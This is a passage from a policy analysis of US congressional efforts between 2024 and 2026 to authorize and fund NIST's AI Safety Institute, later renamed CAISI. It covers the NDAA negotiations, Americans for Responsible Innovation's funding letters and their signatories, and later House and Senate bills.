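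But the election had given the bill's opponents a reason to wait. Castro told Roll Call in November that Republicans thought the institute's remit was too broad and might prefer to "hit pause" until they controlled both chambers. Cruz was about to take over from Cantwell as chair of the Commerce Committee, so he could expect to get better terms in January than by compromising in December.

The negotiators released the final text of the NDAA on 7 December. Axios reported that the AI package was not in it. The text did include pilot programmes for military uses of AI, an AI Security Center at the National Security Agency, and over $3 billion to remove Chinese equipment from American telephone networks. Cruz's committee colleagues had fought over the equipment removal money at the July markup, so a disputed measure could still get in if enough Republicans wanted it. The text also omitted the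 CREATE AI Act. K&L Gates' *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025) noted that the defence bill had been expected to be the last chance for AI legislation in that Congress.

Three days later Schumer said on the Senate floor that the talks had been going well until the election, and that then "Senate Republicans chose to walk away" (Congressional Record, 2024). In the same speech he thanked Young and Rounds for their work and blamed a "handful" of Republicans for the impasse. The second account is more accurate. Axios also attributed the failure to a few Republican hold-outs, and named only Cruz. Cruz said he objected because the bills extended the regulatory approach of Biden and the Democrats. He had said much the same in July, so the election mainly changed his bargaining position.

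An exasperated Young told Axios that no one had ever "offered a substantive objection" to the bill. Cruz had offered several, although most concerned Biden's order or what other agencies might do later. Young promised to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress and said he would be happy to rename it.

ARI had done most of what an outside group can do. In October it had sent its letter to the leaders of both chambers, who would decide what went into the NDAA, and on 21 November it joined the wider appeal for a package of AI bills. That is its last known public step on the bills before they lapsed. But its main asset, the support of large companies, carried little weight with Cruz, the senator who mattered most. ARI had answered doubts about the institute by recruiting more of these companies, and to anyone who believed that the bill was a scheme by large AI companies, each new signature looked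 like more evidence. The letters might have worked better on Cruz if they had been signed by fewer technology giants and more of the small firms he said he was defending.

On 18 December Congress gave final approval to the NDAA, which contained what Mintz (2024) called the first and probably only AI provisions the 118th Congress would pass. On the same day, Cantwell formally reported S. 4178 to the Senate, 20 weeks after her committee had approved it, and the bill went onto the Senate's calendar as number 725. The delay probably made no difference, because the leaders could have put the bill's text into the NDAA without waiting for the report. Neither S. 4178 nor H.R. 9497 had received a floor vote when the Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and both lapsed.

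## Did ARI get the money it asked for, and did the institute survive without the law?

On 23 April 2024, five days after Cantwell and Young introduced S. 4178, ARI and four other groups asked Congress for $47.7 million more for NIST's AI work. Congress did not provide that increase for fiscal year 2025, and for 2026 it capped the institute's funding at $10 million, the amount it had received in 2024. The institute survived without the bill or Biden's executive order, but under a new name and with closer ties to the White House.

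### A request for more than the institute

ARI led the letter with BSA, a software trade association; the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit; the Federation of American Scientists; and Public Knowledge. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) published the version for Senate appropriators, which has 88 signatories. Gastfriend (2024) counted more than 90 in *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request* and gave a longer list that includes Meta, Nasdaq and Intuit.

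The signatories wanted NIST to spend the money on AI research, standards and testing, through the account that pays for its laboratories. AISI was only part of this request, which also mentioned NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The signatories did not say how NIST should divide the money. The lead groups had different priorities. In ARI's announcement, BSA's Victoria Espinel praised the framework, while Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety praised the institute.

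Congress had just provided $10 million to establish AISI within NIST in fiscal year 2024, but it had also cut NIST's total budget by more than 10 percent. Many of NIST's buildings were in disrepair, and the signatories complained that researchers were losing time to workarounds.

Robusto later made ARI's economic case more fully in *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, arguing that NIST should develop test methods for the whole industry because no single company has much reason to do so. This would also make it easier for new firms to enter the market, Robusto argued. This is a good argument for public funding, but it does not show that $47.7 million was the right amount. Robusto also compared NIST to the agencies that helped create the internet. The comparison is loose, because the Defense Department's research agency and the National Science Foundation built networks, while the body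 most like NIST in that history, the Internet Engineering Task Force, is not a federal agency.

### What Congress provided

The federal fiscal year begins on 1 October, so the 2024 letter was about money for October 2024 to September 2025.

| Fiscal year | ARI's request | Proposals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None | | $10 million for AISI; over 10% less for NIST as a whole |
| 2025 | $47.7 million more for NIST's AI work (April 2024) | Senate committee: NIST's request in full. House: $83.5 million below NIST's request | Full-year extension of 2024 funding (March 2025) |
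| 2026 | The same $47.7 million (May 2025) | President's outline: no mention of NIST's AI work | At least $55 million for NIST's AI work, with up to $10 million of it for CAISI |
| 2027 | An increase, with no sum named (April 2026) | Administration: $28 million for CAISI. House committee: $1.3 billion for NIST. Senate committee: $1.1 billion for NIST | Unsettled in mid-November 2026 |

ARI came closest to its funding goal in the first year. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed to fund NIST's request in full, which Robusto welcomed, but the House proposed far less. The two chambers never settled the difference and instead extended the previous year's funding in a law that took effect on 15 March 2025. NIST did not get the increase the Senate committee had proposed, but it could still spend up to $10 million a year on the institute.

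Two months later Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) repeated the request with a smaller coalition. The $47.7 million was by then awkward to defend, because it came from the budget NIST had submitted under Biden in March 2024. NIST had not yet submitted a budget under Trump, whose own outline gave the agency a single line, so the coalition was asking a Republican Congress to meet a request that the agency's new leadership had not made. The signatories had said in 2024 that the money would lay a foundation for "responsible development and deployment", but now they said it would help stop people from misusing AI against public safety and national security.

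NIST's total funding rose from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026. MacKenzie, in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, called this a "major increase" and pointed to ARI's letter of the year before. But figures in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) show that about $663 million of the $690 million increase went to earmarks for projects outside NIST, chosen by individual members of Congress. Funding for NIST's laboratories fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million.

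Congress did protect the AI work within that smaller sum. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*, the negotiators directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on its AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million on CAISI. The $55 million was a total for work already under way, whereas the $47.7 million ARI had asked for would have come on top of NIST's existing budget. With less money for the laboratories as a whole, NIST could have paid for an increase of that size only by cutting their other research. Because of inflation, CAISI's maximum of $10 million was worth less than the same amount in 2024.

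In its letter of 21 April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked for more money for both NIST and CAISI in fiscal 2027 but no longer named a sum. Gates and Szakal reported that the administration's own request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million but cut NIST's laboratory funding to $729.2 million. Although the administration had removed "safety" from the center's name, its proposed increase was the largest anyone in government had formally requested for the center.

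Congress had not finished the 2027 budget by mid-November. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill 32–28 on 13 May, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its text on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no figure for CAISI. The House committee's bill would give NIST $1.3 billion, but about $275 million of that is for earmarks, and the laboratories would get slightly less than the administration requested.

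### The large companies stop signing

The number of signatories to ARI's funding letters fell from 88 in 2024 to 24 in 2025 and 26 in 2026, and most of the large companies dropped out. Amazon, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and Salesforce all signed the first letter. Anthropic did not, but it was the only large AI company to sign the second. No leading AI developer signed the third, and its biggest corporate signatory was Workday, a maker of business software. The only companies to sign all three letters were two small AI firms, Leela AI and Trustible. BSA, which had helped lead the first letter, and ITI, ARI's partner in the campaign for a statute, signed neither of the later two.

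ARI may simply have approached fewer companies. But the change of government probably mattered too, because by May 2025 a company that signed would have been asking Congress for money the president had not requested, for an office that still had "safety" in its name. By 2026 ARI was also openly quarreling with much of the industry over preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal law. Around the time of the third letter, Carson accused the technology industry of "furiously lobbying" Congress to replace state AI laws with voluntary commitments, in a statement quoted in MacKenzie's *Representatives Lieu, Obernolte Introduce AI Bill*.

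The companies may still have supported the center, and could do so through trade groups without putting their names next to ARI's. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), another trade group, signed the 2026 letter, and that summer ITI endorsed a House bill to write the center into law.

### The institute after the repeal

Despite MacKenzie's warning, the institute outlasted the repeal of Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The funding extension that March still let NIST spend money on AISI, and in May ARI's coalition still described NIST as running it under its old name. Congress had never authorized the institute, but had given it some legal basis apart from the order by funding it. That basis was weak because "up to $10 million" allows an agency to spend nothing.

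Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. According to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*, the new name reflected the administration's move away from AI safety and towards rapid growth. CAISI was to be the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research.

CAISI's purpose changed more than the subjects of its tests. In the 2027 request, the administration wanted CAISI to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and help the United States dominate its competitors. But it also wanted CAISI to test commercial systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, much as the 2024 Senate bill had proposed for its testbeds. The request put more emphasis on China, and included plans to analyse the most advanced Chinese models and look for their vulnerabilities.

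CAISI remained small. In February 2026, SIIA's Paul Lekas said that Britain's institute had ten times CAISI's staff and funding. His statement appeared in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a set of endorsements published by the Office of Senator Todd Young. These are a lobbyist's round numbers, but they suggest that the gap the Center for AI Policy had worried about in 2024 persisted.

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). CAISI still had no permanent leader in November, when ABC News reported that its staff were answering to the White House and that it had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

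The end of publication matters most for the argument the coalition made in July 2024, that ordinary businesses needed the institute's help with testing. Research that only officials and AI developers can read does little for a retailer. It may still help the government, which has good reasons to keep some findings on weapons or cyberattacks secret, but those reasons hardly apply to all of CAISI's work.

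The administration changed the institute's name, purpose and reporting lines without asking Congress and without having to abolish it. A statute would have stopped only some of this. S. 4178 would have written the institute's name and its place in NIST into law, but the version that cleared committee did not require a director. H.R. 9497 would have let the head of NIST run the center, the arrangement under which Raman took over. It would also have required a yearly report to Congress on the center's budget and goals, but the center could have submitted that report while keeping its research private.

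### The Senate bill returns

Young and Cantwell reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026 as S. 3952. Axios reported that the bill would authorize CAISI to develop voluntary standards, tests and transparency guidelines with industry. The sponsors kept the main parts of the 2024 bill, including testbeds at the national laboratories and an alliance with other countries on AI standards. They adopted the administration's name for the institute and left out Cruz's ban on encouraging equitable AI design.

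Carson endorsed the bill on the day it was reintroduced. In 2024 he had called authorizing the institute the most important AI policy Congress could pass that year. This time he praised "NIST-led standards and national lab testbeds" as a way to achieve research breakthroughs and keep the United States ahead, and did not mention safety or CAISI. He probably chose words to appeal to a Republican Senate, as the coalition had done in October 2024.

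The bill's last known advance came in June 2026 with the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft by Obernolte, who had led the 2024 House bill, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists S. 3952 among the bills incorporated into the draft.

### Two House bills

Obernolte and Ted Lieu had already introduced H.R. 8516, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), on 27 April. The bill covers subjects ranging from research computing to deepfakes, and its section on CAISI closely follows their 2024 bill. That section would authorize $10 million for one year, expire after six years, and give the center no regulatory power. It also keeps the ban on using information that companies share with the center to regulate them, a ban the Future of Life Institute had called "highly risky".

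Carson called H.R. 8516 a "thoughtful proposal" but said it did not justify overriding state laws. If Congress wanted a national framework, he said, the next step had to be "mandatory testing and evaluation". This demand went considerably further than ARI's campaign in 2024, which promoted an institute that could test models only with a developer's consent, but it was consistent with ARI's stated aim of building regulatory capacity. MacKenzie's announcement described the $10 million as "appropriations", though the bill would only authorize that sum.

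LegiScan's *US HB8516* (2026) shows no action on the bill after its referral to seven House committees on the day Lieu and Obernolte introduced it. With so many committees involved, it was always likely to move slowly as a single bill.

A narrower bill went further. On 18 June Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), with three other Republicans and one Democrat, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later, the last known action on the bill.

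H.R. 9363 would rename CAISI once more, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and it differs more from the 2024 bills than H.R. 8516 does. The text that Obernolte offered at the markup, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), does not contain the word "safety". It would direct the center to:

- help protect AI systems against theft, tampering and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions;
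- make voluntary agreements with developers to test their systems, in classified settings where necessary, for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- evaluate systems from countries such as China and compare them with American ones.

Committee members added standards for AI agents, research on explaining what models do, and the study of AI systems that do AI research on their own. Testing would still be voluntary, the center would have no power to regulate, and the ban on using shared information for regulation would remain.

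The bill would address one of CAISI's current problems by requiring the Commerce Secretary to appoint a qualified director within three months, but it would do less about the others. The director could choose whether to publish evaluations, and could send advice straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office. The Commerce Secretary could study whether to move the center out of NIST. The section would expire after five years, so it would protect the center only temporarily.

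Money was the main issue left open at the markup. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice CAISI's current allotment but less than the $28 million the administration wanted for 2027. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chair, also favoured a higher figure but did not want the increase to endanger the bill. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit of 15 specially recruited experts.

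ARI does not appear to have taken a public position on H.R. 9363. The committee's page, *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*, lists only ITI and SeedAI, a nonprofit, as endorsers, whereas ARI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had endorsed the House bill in 2024. The missing endorsements may mean little, because the committee voted only a week after Obernolte introduced the bill and supporters had hardly any time to organise.

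The Obernolte-Trahan draft would write CAISI into law and give it a larger role than any of the other bills would. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the center would certify independent auditors, and that the largest developers would have to hire these auditors to check whether they were following their own published safety frameworks. That is closer to the mandatory oversight Carson had asked for in April. But the draft would also override many state AI laws, according to Roll Call, and Carson had argued against preemption in the same April statement. In 2024 ARI could support any bill that wrote the institute into law, but now it had to weigh a permanent center against the state laws it wanted to keep, unless Congress passed a separate bill such as H.R. 9363, which would not override them.
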